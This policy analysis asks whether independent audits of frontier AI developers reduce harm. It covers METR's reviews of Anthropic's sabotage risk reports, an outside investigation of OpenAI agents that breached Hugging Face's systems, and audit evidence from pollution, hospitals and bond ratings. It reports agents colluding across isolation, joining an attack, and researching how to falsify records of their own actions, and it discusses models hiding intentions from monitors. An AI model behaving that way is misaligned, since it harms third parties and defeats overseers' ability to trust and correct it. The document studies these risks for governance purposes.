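The most useful result came when METR asked a follow-up question about Anthropic's training. Anthropic had answered that this training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure might teach a model to leave its bad intentions out of the reasoning, and Anthropic's case depended partly on the model being unable to hide them. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic investigated further when METR asked for details, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

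In this case, an outsider's question led Anthropic to discover that it had got something wrong about its own model. Anthropic probably would not have checked at that moment without the question, although its internal critics might have prompted it to check later.

An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the final version listed 3 and 9. METR added some new issues between versions, so the drop is not an exact count of problems solved. In the end, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low.

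METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026 and asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions. It then published two reviews, one of the original report and one of the revised version, so that readers could see what had changed. METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones after the revision (METR, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, 2026). In May, it again published an original and an updated review, this time of Anthropic's argument about the risks of automating AI research (METR, 2026).

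The changes between the versions were mostly to the argument. For example, METR had complained that Anthropic did not specify clearly enough which abilities a model would need to commit sabotage. Answering that complaint improves the report but doesn't make the model less dangerous. METR also urged Anthropic to expand its monitoring of Claude Code, a tool with which the model writes software, from 10% coverage to nearly all of it, which could reduce risk if Anthropic did it. The clearest sign of a change in practice comes from the 2025 review. METR had proposed that Anthropic avoid unnecessary training pressure on the model's reasoning, and Anthropic suggested steps in that direction for future models.

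Some of METR's strongest objections remained. Anthropic had supported its claim about the limits of Opus 4.6 with a survey in which none of 16 employees thought the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher. But five had at first said this was likely or already possible, and they changed their answers only after Anthropic followed up. METR worried that the follow-up had pressured them, and it recommended more rigorous tests.

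The timing also limits what this review could have achieved, because Opus 4.6 had been public for weeks by the time METR finished. METR wrote that those weeks of use without a major incident made it more confident in its conclusion. That safety record was therefore part of the evidence for METR's conclusion and can't also count as a benefit of the review.

Anthropic could veto publication of the 2026 review, a power METR hopes to end in future. METR says that Anthropic made only one redaction, which led METR to reword one minor issue. METR does not discuss payment in either review.

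### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a software company, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI let two staff members from METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, examine what happened. Their report is the most detailed public account by outsiders of a serious incident at a frontier developer.

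Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) are unusually open about the terms of their investigation in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total and, following METR's standard policy, took no payment. OpenAI gave them free use of its GPT-5.6 Sol model to analyse the records, and they estimate this use was worth about $400,000. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

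The investigation was planned for two days, but OpenAI invited the investigators back twice because the data in earlier drafts of their report had gaps. At first they had about 285 transcripts of the agents' actions, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. On the last visit they received almost 1,200 from a broader search, including some they already had. The investigators say both return visits substantially deepened their understanding and led them to revise the report significantly. If the audit had ended on schedule, the public would have received a less complete account without being able to tell.

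The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another when they should have been isolated, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They also found agents researching how to falsify records of their own actions. This is strong evidence that outsiders can reconstruct a very complicated failure if the developer cooperates.

The investigators describe serious limits to their reconstruction. They could not question the main model involved, and they had to request data from OpenAI instead of searching its systems. The three of them had far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which made mistakes they sometimes took a while to notice. Some of the agents in the incident had also been copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigators saw no sign that the model was lying to them, but they could not rule it out.

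OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the work. Wijk and colleagues stated in the report where they thought OpenAI had made an important redaction. This is a useful safeguard because readers can at least see that something is missing.

The agreed scope did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the planned remedies would work. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation should cover the causes in training and the remedies, and could take weeks or months. The case therefore provides a good deal of evidence about detection and reporting, but very little about action or repair. The investigation also began after the harm, so any safety benefit would have to come from preventing the next incident.

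After the investigation, OpenAI made its September pledge on embedded evaluators, and Anthropic planned to have METR independently review incidents that its own models had caused. Nobody can tell whether the companies would have done this without the report, because the attack had already alarmed lawmakers and AI researchers, and OpenAI was following Anthropic's lead.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

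Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the main technical contact for METR and Redwood.

The Wall Street Journal first reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI dismissed three researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, a commentary by thezvi that is sympathetic to the researchers, quotes that report. The three then gave their own account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was losing his job because of how he communicated with METR, but did not explain what he had done wrong or put anything in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing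 of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and had implied that he leaked intellectual property, which he denied. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason for firing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said she had once needed this access for work and could not get the IT department to remove it. All three believed the stated reasons were pretexts, as NPR reported in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

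OpenAI rejected this. It told NPR that the three had violated its policies more than once and that their mishandling of information went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. In a public statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said its investigation had uncovered a significant breach of trust that the researchers did not mention in their letter. It denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns. It also said it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors. METR declined to comment.

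The public evidence does not show who is right. OpenAI has not said what the further breach was, and a company may have legitimate reasons for keeping such details private. But the effect on auditing depends largely on what the remaining employees believe. Wijk and colleagues relied on nine researchers speaking candidly, and METR's check of Anthropic's answers depended on employees volunteering for interviews. If staff think they might lose their jobs for talking to an evaluator, the evaluator will learn less, whatever its contract allows. The dismissed researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, which would help whichever side is right.

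Evaluators face a related pressure. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator behind the state's new auditor laws, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators had said to her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in". Her account is second-hand and she named nobody, so it doesn't show how often evaluators soften findings. But it suggests an evaluator that refuses payment, as METR does, would still not be fully independent, because it would need access.

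### New York's audits of hiring tools

In all the frontier cases above, the developer had agreed to give outsiders access. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in 2023, makes audits compulsory. An employer that uses certain automated tools to choose candidates must get a yearly independent audit for bias, publish a summary of the results and notify the candidates.

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had student investigators look for these audits on the websites of several hundred employers. The students found them at only a small minority. This doesn't show that most of the employers were breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if it plays a large enough part in the decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs does. An employer without a published audit might be breaking the law, might have decided that the law did not apply,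 or might not use such a tool.

The New York State Comptroller later reviewed how the city enforced the law. The Comptroller's staff in effect ran an independent back-check by re-examining companies that the responsible city department had already checked, and they identified many more possible violations than the department had. This suggests that evidence of compliance is missing at least partly because enforcement was weak.

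The lesson for frontier AI is that a legislature can require audits and still leave companies to decide whether they need one. Illinois instead bases the requirement on computing power and revenue, which are harder to dispute. Neither the study nor the Comptroller's review measured whether employers discriminated less. Local Law 144 does not require employers to act on audit results, so a fully compliant employer could publish an audit that showed bias and keep using the tool.

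### Naming companies in public

The nearest thing to a controlled comparison in AI auditing is *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru of commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. It named the three companies tested, Microsoft, IBM and Megvii, and showed that their programs made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men.

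In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test after the three companies named in the first audit had released new versions. Their errors had fallen, most for darker-skinned women. Raji and Buolamwini also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named, and both did worse than all three companies on the same photographs.

The comparison group makes this stronger than the frontier cases. If every company's software had been improving at the same rate anyway, Amazon and Kairos should have improved too. To estimate the effect of the audit properly, a researcher would calculate

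effect = (*N*₂ − *N*₁) − (*U*₂ − *U*₁)

where *N* is the error rate of the named companies, *U* is that of the unnamed ones, and the numbers stand for the first and second tests. The second bracket removes any improvement that happened across the industry. Unfortunately nobody had measured *U*₁, because the first audit left Amazon and Kairos out. They might have been improving just as fast from a worse starting point.

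These results also call for caution because the auditors tested only five companies, which they did not choose at random. The named companies knew what kind of test to expect, so their test results may have improved more than their software's performance for real users. An error rate on a set of photographs is a proxy for harms such as the wrongful treatment of someone the software misjudges.

Still, the result makes it quite plausible that a public audit can lead companies to fix a fault. It is less clear that this would happen with frontier models. These auditors needed no permission to run the test or publish the results, and anyone could repeat the test. An auditor who examines confidential safeguards can rarely expose a company's faults publicly in this way, and a tendency to deceive is harder to correct than an easily measured error.

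### Europe's audits of online platforms

The European Union's Digital Services Act makes the largest online platforms and search engines pay for an independent audit every year. They must publish the audit reports and explain how they will respond to the auditors' recommendations. This system resembles what several American lawmakers want for AI, and has been running for longer.

No study appears to have measured whether these audits have reduced harm to users. Such a study would be difficult because the Act imposed the audits on all the largest platforms at once, along with duties to assess and reduce their risks, so a fall in harm could be due to the other duties. Researchers could use the published reports to check whether a platform carried out a recommendation and whether the same problem returned the next year. That would show whether the platform acted and perhaps whether it fixed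 the problem, but not whether users were any safer.

### The cases against the chain

In the table, a dash means that the case offers little or no evidence about the link.

| Case | Comparison | Scope | Detection | Reporting | Action | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI and ChatGPT Agent | None | — | Two new vulnerabilities | Immediate, to OpenAI | Fix within one business day | No retest described |
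| UK AISI and OpenAI, 2025 | Same safeguards before and after | — | More than a dozen reports | Direct, to OpenAI | Several kinds of fix | Attacks became harder |
| CAISI, UK AISI and Anthropic | Successive versions of the safeguards | — | Faults before and after release | Direct, to Anthropic | Patches and a restructuring | Anthropic's word |
| UK AISI and GPT-5.5 | None for the final version | — | Universal jailbreak in six hours | To OpenAI | Several updates | UK AISI could not verify |
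| METR's reviews of Anthropic | Drafts before and after review | Anthropic's argument about sabotage | One mistaken answer corrected | Public, subject to Anthropic's review | Mostly changes to the text | — |
| Hugging Face investigation | None | Seven agreed questions | Detailed reconstruction | Public, with redactions | Outside the scope | Outside the scope |
| Local Law 144 | City's checks against the Comptroller's | Employers judge whether the law applies | — | Few published audits | Law requires none | — |
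| *Actionable Auditing* | Named against unnamed companies | One task, public products | Large differences in error | Public, with names | New versions released | Lower error on the same test |
| Digital Services Act | None | Largest platforms | — | Public reports | Platforms must respond | — |

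## What do studies of auditors in other industries show, and does it carry over to AI?

None of the AI cases compared harm at audited companies with harm at similar companies that had no auditor. Researchers who study factories, hospitals, bond markets and workplaces have more data, because these industries contain hundreds or thousands of organisations and the harm is often common enough to count. The best experiment, on factories in India, shows that changing how auditors are assigned and paid can reduce pollution, but some of the other studies found small effects or none.

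### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, the High Court of Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in western India, has required a yearly environmental audit of factories with a high potential to pollute. Each factory hires and pays its own auditor, who is supposed to visit in three seasons, measure what leaves the pipes and chimneys, and send a report to the state's pollution regulator.

Almost nobody trusted the audit system, even though its rules looked strict. An audit firm could not work for the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were probably skipping measurements. The regulator only skimmed the reports because it thought they were inaccurate. Industry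 then asked the High Court to abolish the audits, arguing that the regulator never followed up on them, but lost the case.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement during the audit years 2009 and 2010. Their sample was all 473 plants subject to these audits around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They chose about half by lot, and changed four things for those plants:

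1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, 45,000 rupees in the first year, which was enough to cover the work.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced back-checks on a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They measured the same pollutants in the same places, typically about ten days later.
4. In the second year the fee depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

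The other plants kept hiring and paying their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of these plants without warning the auditors, so the researchers could compare how honestly auditors reported under the two systems.

Under the ordinary system, auditors often lied. They reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, 150 milligrams per cubic metre, whereas the colleges found 59% above it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit. Only 19% of the colleges' readings fell in that range, so the auditors' results can't be explained by plants cleaning up just enough to comply. Across all the pollutants, 29% of readings in the ordinary audits falsely showed compliance.

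The reform cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked for plants in both groups, and these firms reported more pollution at the plants where the reform applied, so the improvement can't have come only from honest auditors replacing dishonest ones. In the reformed audits, 39% of the particle readings still fell just under the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks, so some cheating seems to have continued.

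About six months after the last audits, the researchers commissioned an independent survey of pollution at both groups of plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed plants. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings are spread.) For biochemical oxygen demand, a measure of how much oxygen waste water uses up in the river it flows into, one standard deviation was 203 milligrams per litre at plants whose waste water received no further treatment. A fall of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre, more than the legal limit of 30.

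The finding on pollution is much less secure than the one on honesty. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction in pollution runs from about 0.02 to 0.41 standard deviations. Part of the difference comes from a few plants in the ordinary group with extremely high readings. When the researchers capped all readings at the 99th percentile, the estimate fell to 0.11. They argue that the extreme readings were genuine, since these plants had a history of violations and had high readings for other pollutants too. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the estimate for air pollution was close to zero.

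The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. Pollution fell without a clear rise in compliance because the reductions came from the dirtiest plants, which had started furthest above the limit.

The regulator's enforcement habits probably explain why those plants responded. It threatened closure or ordered the plant's power cut in over 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of cases where a reading was under one and a half times the limit. The auditors had become more honest about plants of every kind, but only the plants that risked closure had much reason to clean up. In the chain from scope to repair, better reporting reduced harm where somebody was likely to act on the report.

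Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of about $7,300, though they call these figures far from definitive. They also point out that two years may be too short a test, because the colleges could eventually collude with the auditors whose work they checked.

### What the experiment cannot separate

The experiment can't show which of the four changes produced the results, because every plant in the reformed group got all four. Testing every combination would have meant splitting the plants into 16 groups of about 30, too small to give useful estimates.

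The researchers also doubted that some of the changes would work alone. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with some back-checks. If nobody checked the auditors' work, they could take a higher fee and still invent readings or accept bribes. Assigning auditors at random wouldn't help much if the fee were too low to cover the cost of the measurements.

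Some evidence is available about the separate parts of the reform. When pay for accuracy began in the second year, the pollution that auditors reported at the reformed plants rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the trend. But this change was not randomised, so something else that happened at the same time could have caused the rise. The evidence about the back-checks is weaker. Once the colleges began checking ordinary plants, auditors who had recently had a reading checked became more accurate at those plants, presumably because they realised it could happen again.

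There is another limit that matters more for AI. Both groups of plants had auditors, so the experiment compared two kinds of audit and had no group without audits. The benefit of a reformed audit over no audit at all is

(*H*₀ − *H*₁) + (*H*₁ − *H*₂)

where *H*₀ is the harm without audits, *H*₁ is the harm with ordinary audits and *H*₂ is the harm with reformed ones. The Gujarat experiment measured only the second bracket.

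The first bracket could be positive, zero or negative. In the invented case, each of the five developers has a 10% yearly chance of a serious incident without audits. If ordinary audits lowered this risk to 9% and reformed audits lowered it to 7%, an experiment like Gujarat's would find a difference of two percentage points, although reformed audits lowered the risk by three points compared with no audits. If ordinary audits instead raised the risk to 11% by creating false assurance, the experiment would find a difference of four points, but the reduction compared with no audits would still be three. The Gujarat result therefore supports replacing bad audits with better ones, but it is weaker evidence for introducing audits where there are none, as Illinois is doing.

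### More inspections in the same state

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports another experiment that the team ran in Gujarat at the same time. They worked with the regulator to double the rate at which its own inspectors visited a group of plants. The experiment required the regulator to choose the targets of the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly.

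The extra inspections were assigned at random, so most went to plants that were less worth inspecting. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it concentrated on those it suspected of serious violations. Half the plants got less than one inspection a year, while those it expected to be the dirtiest might get ten. The random inspections found fewer extreme violators than the targeted ones did. Duflo and colleagues modeled the regulator's choices and estimated that its targeted inspections reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would have. This estimate comes from simulations, so it depends on the model as well as the experiment. They also concluded that the regulator knew too little about which plants were polluting and that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

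The results of the two experiments are consistent. Extra inspections had little effect when they fell on plants that the regulator was unlikely to punish, whereas more honest reports had some effect because they exposed plants that it was likely to punish. Legislation that only doubled the number of AI audits might likewise have little effect, particularly if auditors spent the extra time on products that were already fairly safe.

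### Hospitals

Hospital accreditation is closer to what many people imagine for AI auditing. Private experts visit a complicated organisation, examine its procedures and decide whether it meets a standard. US hospitals can seek accreditation from a private body, usually the Joint Commission, or have state officials review them.

*Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 that had gone through state reviews (Commins, *Patient Outcomes No Better For Joint Commission–Accredited Hospitals Than Peers*). The study used the records of more than 4.2 million Medicare patients over 65. It found no difference in death rates and only slightly fewer readmissions at the accredited hospitals (Crist, Reuters Health). Hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission did no better than those accredited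 by its less famous competitors.

This observational study compared two very different groups of hospitals. In the American College of Surgeons' *Study on value of accreditation falls flat on methodology, patient focus* (2019), Dr Pellegrini pointed out that 93% of the state-reviewed hospitals had fewer than 100 beds, while 66% of those accredited by the Joint Commission had more. The accredited group included 216 major teaching hospitals, and the state-reviewed group had none. Large teaching hospitals treat the sickest patients, and the billing records did not show how ill each patient was. Four of the six operations in the study are rare in small hospitals, so the comparison of surgical deaths was based mainly on hip replacements.

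These good objections suggest that the study could have missed a real benefit of accreditation. But accredited hospitals may have more money to spend on improving care, which would make accreditation look better than it is. Nobody can tell from these data which bias is larger.

Pellegrini also disputed that the result was null. He wrote that among patients with medical conditions, deaths were lower at accredited hospitals by the conventional statistical test, and that the difference came to 12,000 deaths over more than three million patients. That is about four deaths per thousand patients, which would be a large benefit if accreditation caused it. But he had just argued that the two groups were too different for any valid comparison. If so, the data can't show whether accreditation saved 12,000 lives or none.

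The state-reviewed hospitals were inspected too, so the study compares private accreditation with government review. Even a perfectly reliable null result would not mean that hospitals would be equally safe without inspections.

Pellegrini cites a Joint Commission review of 170 articles with a statistical analysis, of which 135 favoured accreditation or certification, 22 were neutral, 9 had mixed results and 4 were negative. This count gives weak studies as much weight as strong ones and does not show how large the benefits were. Researchers may also have been less likely to publish null results, and the Joint Commission has a financial interest in the findings because it sells accreditation.

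Researchers at the Cochrane network, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, were much more selective. They looked for controlled studies of whether external inspection against standards improves health care, found very few that qualified, and drew no firm conclusion about the effect on patients. The two reviews differ mostly in what the researchers counted as evidence.

Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017), in *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at US hospitals*, compared each hospital with itself to avoid comparing unlike hospitals. They examined Medicare admissions at 1,984 hospitals that the Joint Commission visited between 2008 and 2012, from three weeks before each visit to three weeks after. The Joint Commission does not announce the exact dates of its visits, so patients admitted in the week of a visit should be much like those admitted just before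 or after.

Patients admitted during an accreditation visit were slightly less likely to die within 30 days. This is some of the best evidence that outside inspectors can affect a serious outcome, and differences between hospitals that seek accreditation and those that don't can't easily explain it. It does not show that accreditation as a whole saves lives. If staff took more care during the visit and then relaxed, the benefit would last about a week, much like the extra cleaning in English hospitals during inspections. If the visits caused lasting improvements, comparing them with the weeks afterwards would understate the benefit, because those weeks would be safer too.

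The hospital evidence somewhat supports embedding evaluators in AI companies, because they would be there all year. But nobody knows whether employees would stay careful once an evaluator became a familiar colleague.

### Bond ratings

A rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Like an AI auditor, it can see private information and gives a verdict that outsiders rely on. Agencies in the United States used to sell their ratings to investors, but in the 1970s they began to charge the companies whose bonds they rated.

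Moody's began charging issuers before Standard & Poor's did. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after Standard & Poor's made the change. While Standard & Poor's still charged investors, Moody's ratings tended to be higher. After Standard & Poor's also began charging issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The comparison helps rule out a general improvement in companies' finances as the cause, because that should have raised both agencies' ratings.

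Jiang and colleagues found that the increase in Standard & Poor's ratings was concentrated among bonds where the agency had most to gain from pleasing the issuer, as one would expect if money influenced its judgement. The increase alone would not show that the ratings had become worse, because the agency might have been too harsh before, or its new clients might have given it better information.

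Duflo and colleagues mention two other 2011 studies with similar findings. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by an agency that charged issuers and one that charged investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by issuers plausibly had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang studied a single agency and found that the team monitoring existing ratings of complex debt was more accurate than the more commercially minded team that issued them. The gap between the two teams' judgements also predicted later downgrades.

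The Gujarat experiment was randomised but changed four things at once, whereas the history of Standard & Poor's isolates the effect of payment much better but involves no random assignment. Together they make it very plausible that an auditor's source of income affects what it reports. However, the bond studies don't measure harm to investors, so only the Gujarat experiment shows how changing auditors' incentives affected the outcome that people care about.

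### Workplace safety in California

The closest thing to a comparison between inspection and no inspection comes from California, where the state's workplace safety agency randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries to inspect. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) matched these with similar workplaces that had been eligible for a random inspection but had not received one.

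Injuries and their cost fell at the inspected workplaces relative to the others. The researchers looked for resulting job cuts or lost sales and detected none. This is reassuring, although the study could have missed a small loss.

The study is valuable because it measures injuries rather than the number of faults inspectors found. But the inspectors were government officials who could impose fines, and private auditors who report to a company's board might have much less effect.

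Random inspections worked in California but did little in Gujarat, possibly because many of the Gujarati plants already knew the inspectors and had learned that moderate violations would go unpunished. A first visit may also teach a company more than an additional one. Neither study tests these explanations.

### Why Enron does not give a failure rate

People who distrust auditors often mention Enron, an American energy company that went bankrupt in 2001 after concealing debts and exaggerating its profits. Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's largest accounting firms, had approved Enron's accounts while also earning large fees from the company for consulting.

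Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, failed badly despite having a great reputation and thousands of other clients. Linda DeAngelo argued that a firm with many clients should be harder to corrupt because it has so much to lose. Andersen did lose practically everything, and that risk hadn't prevented its failure. But one case can't refute her argument, which was about what large firms tend to do.

A list of scandals also cannot show how often auditors fail, because the failure rate depends on how many companies had false accounts and how many of these the auditors caught. Suppose, with invented figures, that serious frauds at ten companies become scandals. If auditors quietly stopped such frauds at 40 other companies, they missed 20% of the total, but if they stopped them at only 2 others, they missed 83%.

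The true number of failures may also be larger than the number of scandals, since some frauds are never discovered. Even a correct failure rate would leave out the frauds that managers never attempted because they expected an audit. For the same reasons, a few famous cases of AI agents escaping from audited developers' test environments, or the absence of such cases, would not show whether audits work.

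The American reforms after Enron and similar scandals were less radical than Gujarat's, because companies still choose and pay their own auditors. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created an outside body that decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and fines them. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission supported a rule forcing companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt it. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no enacted reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors, so AI policymakers have no long record of Gujarat's model in finance to consult.

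Brundage and colleagues recommend applying the American arrangement to AI, with an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an audit firm's accreditation. They also say there is an urgent need to explore alternatives to having developers pay their auditors. The evidence from Gujarat and the bond market supports the second suggestion more directly than the first.

### Would Gujarat's results carry over to AI?

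These studies cover different kinds of auditing, so averaging their results and applying the average to AI would be a mistake. Raji and colleagues compared audit systems in fields such as finance, transport and health care, and found differences in how auditors are chosen and paid, what they can see, which standards they apply and what has to happen after they report. Any of these differences could determine whether an audit works.

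The philosopher Nancy Cartwright and the economist Jeremy Hardie offer a better approach in *Evidence-Based Policy* (2012). They argue that a successful trial shows only that a policy worked in one place. Predicting whether it will work elsewhere requires knowing which supporting conditions it needed and whether the new place has them. In a well-known example, pupils in Tennessee learnt more when an experiment put them in smaller classes, with the help of good teachers and adequate space. California then hurriedly cut class sizes across the state, where both were in short supply. Schools had to hire many inexperienced teachers and find extra rooms, and the results were disappointing.

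Gujarat's reform had at least five supporting conditions.

The first was a measurable harm. A technician could sample a plant's outlet and measure the pollution, which was what the regulator wanted to reduce. This holds for only part of frontier AI. Testers can measure how much effort it takes to break a safeguard. It is much harder to measure a model's tendency to deceive its users, and serious incidents are too rare to be used as a yearly measure for each developer. No single instrument could measure everything that Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover: misuse, unintended behaviour, the theft of models and data, and social effects such as addiction to AI.

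Gujarat also had an agreed limit for each pollutant. An auditor who measured 300 milligrams of particles per cubic metre and reported 140 had plainly lied about a violation. Frontier AI has few such limits. In Illinois the auditor will have to judge whether a developer has "substantially" complied with the law, and two competent auditors could honestly disagree. If they did, a back-check would not show whether the first auditor was corrupt or just had a different opinion.

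Audits of companies' environmental, social and governance records cover everything from carbon emissions to executive pay. Raji and colleagues warn that the standards are so vague that certificates risk becoming "cheap talk". Audits of AI developers could have the same problem if they covered every possible risk without defining what counts as a failure. The standards authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning could help, but companies that write their own limits have a reason to make them easy to meet.

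Third, Gujarat had many plants and plenty of auditors. In the first year 42 audit firms worked in the sample, and more of them wanted to join the reformed system than it could use, so no single firm was indispensable. There are only a handful of frontier AI developers and few organisations that can examine them. A state might therefore have to choose an auditor at random from a list of three, and it would find it hard to remove any of them.

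But some of the mechanism would still work with small numbers. A plant manager who can't choose or dismiss the auditor loses that influence even if there is no other plant in the state. The researchers needed large numbers mainly to measure the effect. AI auditors would probably need longer assignments, though. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year where getting to know a client takes a lot of work, as it certainly does with an AI company.

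The fourth condition was that a second team could repeat the reading. The colleges used the same methods as the auditors, usually within a couple of weeks. In one respect this is easier with AI than with a factory, because a developer can keep an exact copy of the model and its safeguards, while the water an auditor sampled has flowed away. But someone has to require the developer to keep that copy and give the second team access to it. Otherwise the system may have changed by the time the second team arrives, and neither team will know whether a different result comes from a mistake or a new version. Interviews with employees are harder to repeat, because people remember what they told the first auditor.

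Finally, Gujarat had a regulator that punished violations. In the year before the experiment, it cited about a quarter of the plants, and about a tenth lost their utilities at least once. Frontier AI in the United States mostly lacks such a regulator. The White House accord has no penalties, Illinois's audits do not begin until 2028, and California's proposed power to shut down dangerous models is not yet law. The Gujarat plants that faced little risk of severe punishment hardly changed their behaviour, even though their auditors had become much more honest. This is probably the experiment's most important lesson for people who expect publicity and a board committee to be enough.

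The result also depended on the plants knowing how to reduce pollution. Filters and scrubbers for cleaning smoke were already on the market, and waste water treatment is an old technology. AI developers can close a security gap, but they may not know how to remove a dangerous tendency from a model. In that case, a developer afraid of the consequences could do little except keep the model out of use.

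Auditors in Gujarat also lied often, which left more room for improvement. Nobody knows how often AI auditors suppress or falsify their findings, and in the public cases the more obvious problems were limited access, narrow scope and too little time. If most AI auditors are already honest, changing who pays them will achieve less. In the invented chain of five probabilities, an auditor that found a dangerous fault had a 0.8 chance of reporting it. Raising that chance to 1 would lower each developer's yearly risk only from 8.7% to 8.3%. Raising it from 0.3 to 0.8 would lower the risk from 9.5% to 8.7%, twice the reduction.

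So we shouldn't use the size of Gujarat's effect on pollution as a forecast for AI. The finding that auditors respond to their incentives is much more likely to carry over, because it appears in both Indian factories and American bond markets and doesn't depend on what the auditors are measuring. The finding that companies then reduce harm is less likely to carry over, because it requires a credible threat and a known way to fix the problem.

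Tests of safeguards against misuse come closest to the conditions in Gujarat. UK AISI already records how long it takes to break these safeguards. A regulator could set a minimum time, have a second team repeat the test on a stored copy, and fine any developer whose safeguards broke sooner. It could not yet do the same for a model's honesty or a company's safety culture, because even an assigned and well-paid auditor would have no agreed limit to apply.

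## How much should a plausible but untested mechanism count?

The argument for frontier AI audits rests mostly on a plausible account of how they would reduce harm, because nobody has compared harm with and without them. Doctors and philosophers of medicine have argued for decades about how far to trust this kind of reasoning. Many medical treatments that seemed likely to work because of their mechanism failed in practice, and some killed people.

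### A story and the evidence for it

The American paediatrician Benjamin Spock advised parents to put babies to sleep on their stomachs, because a baby lying on its back might vomit, inhale the vomit and die. The clinical pharmacologist Jeffrey Aronson recounts that parents followed this advice until studies showed that babies should sleep on their backs. Every step in Spock's account was possible, but he hadn't tested whether the advice prevented deaths.

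*The EBM+ movement* (Wilde, 2023) describes two common problems with reasoning from mechanisms. One is story-telling, where a gripping account of how something works can persuade people to stop investigating. The other is incompleteness, where researchers may understand part of a mechanism correctly but miss another part that cancels the benefit.

A mechanism remains speculative until someone shows that each step happens in practice. There is a little evidence of this kind for AI audits, such as OpenAI's quick repair of ChatGPT Agent. But the size of the benefit depends on how often testers find serious faults and developers fix them, which is hard to estimate from a few successes.

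*The use of mechanistic evidence in drug approval* draws a distinction between evidence *for* a mechanism and evidence *from* a mechanism, and the same distinction applies to audits. A researcher who confirms that developers act on audit reports has evidence for the mechanism. A legislator who infers that audits will therefore prevent incidents is using the mechanism as evidence for a further claim, which could be false even if developers do act on the reports.

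### Does a causal claim need a mechanism?

In 2007 the philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued that scientists need evidence of both correlation and mechanism to establish that one thing causes another. In a more recent wording, which Wilde quotes, both are "normally" needed in medicine. The mechanism must link the supposed cause and effect and account for their correlation.

Evidence of correlation and evidence of mechanism are each supposed to make up for a weakness in the other. A correlation may be due to chance or to some other difference between the groups. Wilde cites a pooled analysis of randomised trials in which patients did better on homeopathic treatments than on placebo. This did not establish that homeopathy works, partly because nobody had established a mechanism by which it could. A mechanism may omit an opposing effect, but a measured correlation reflects the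 net result of all the effects.

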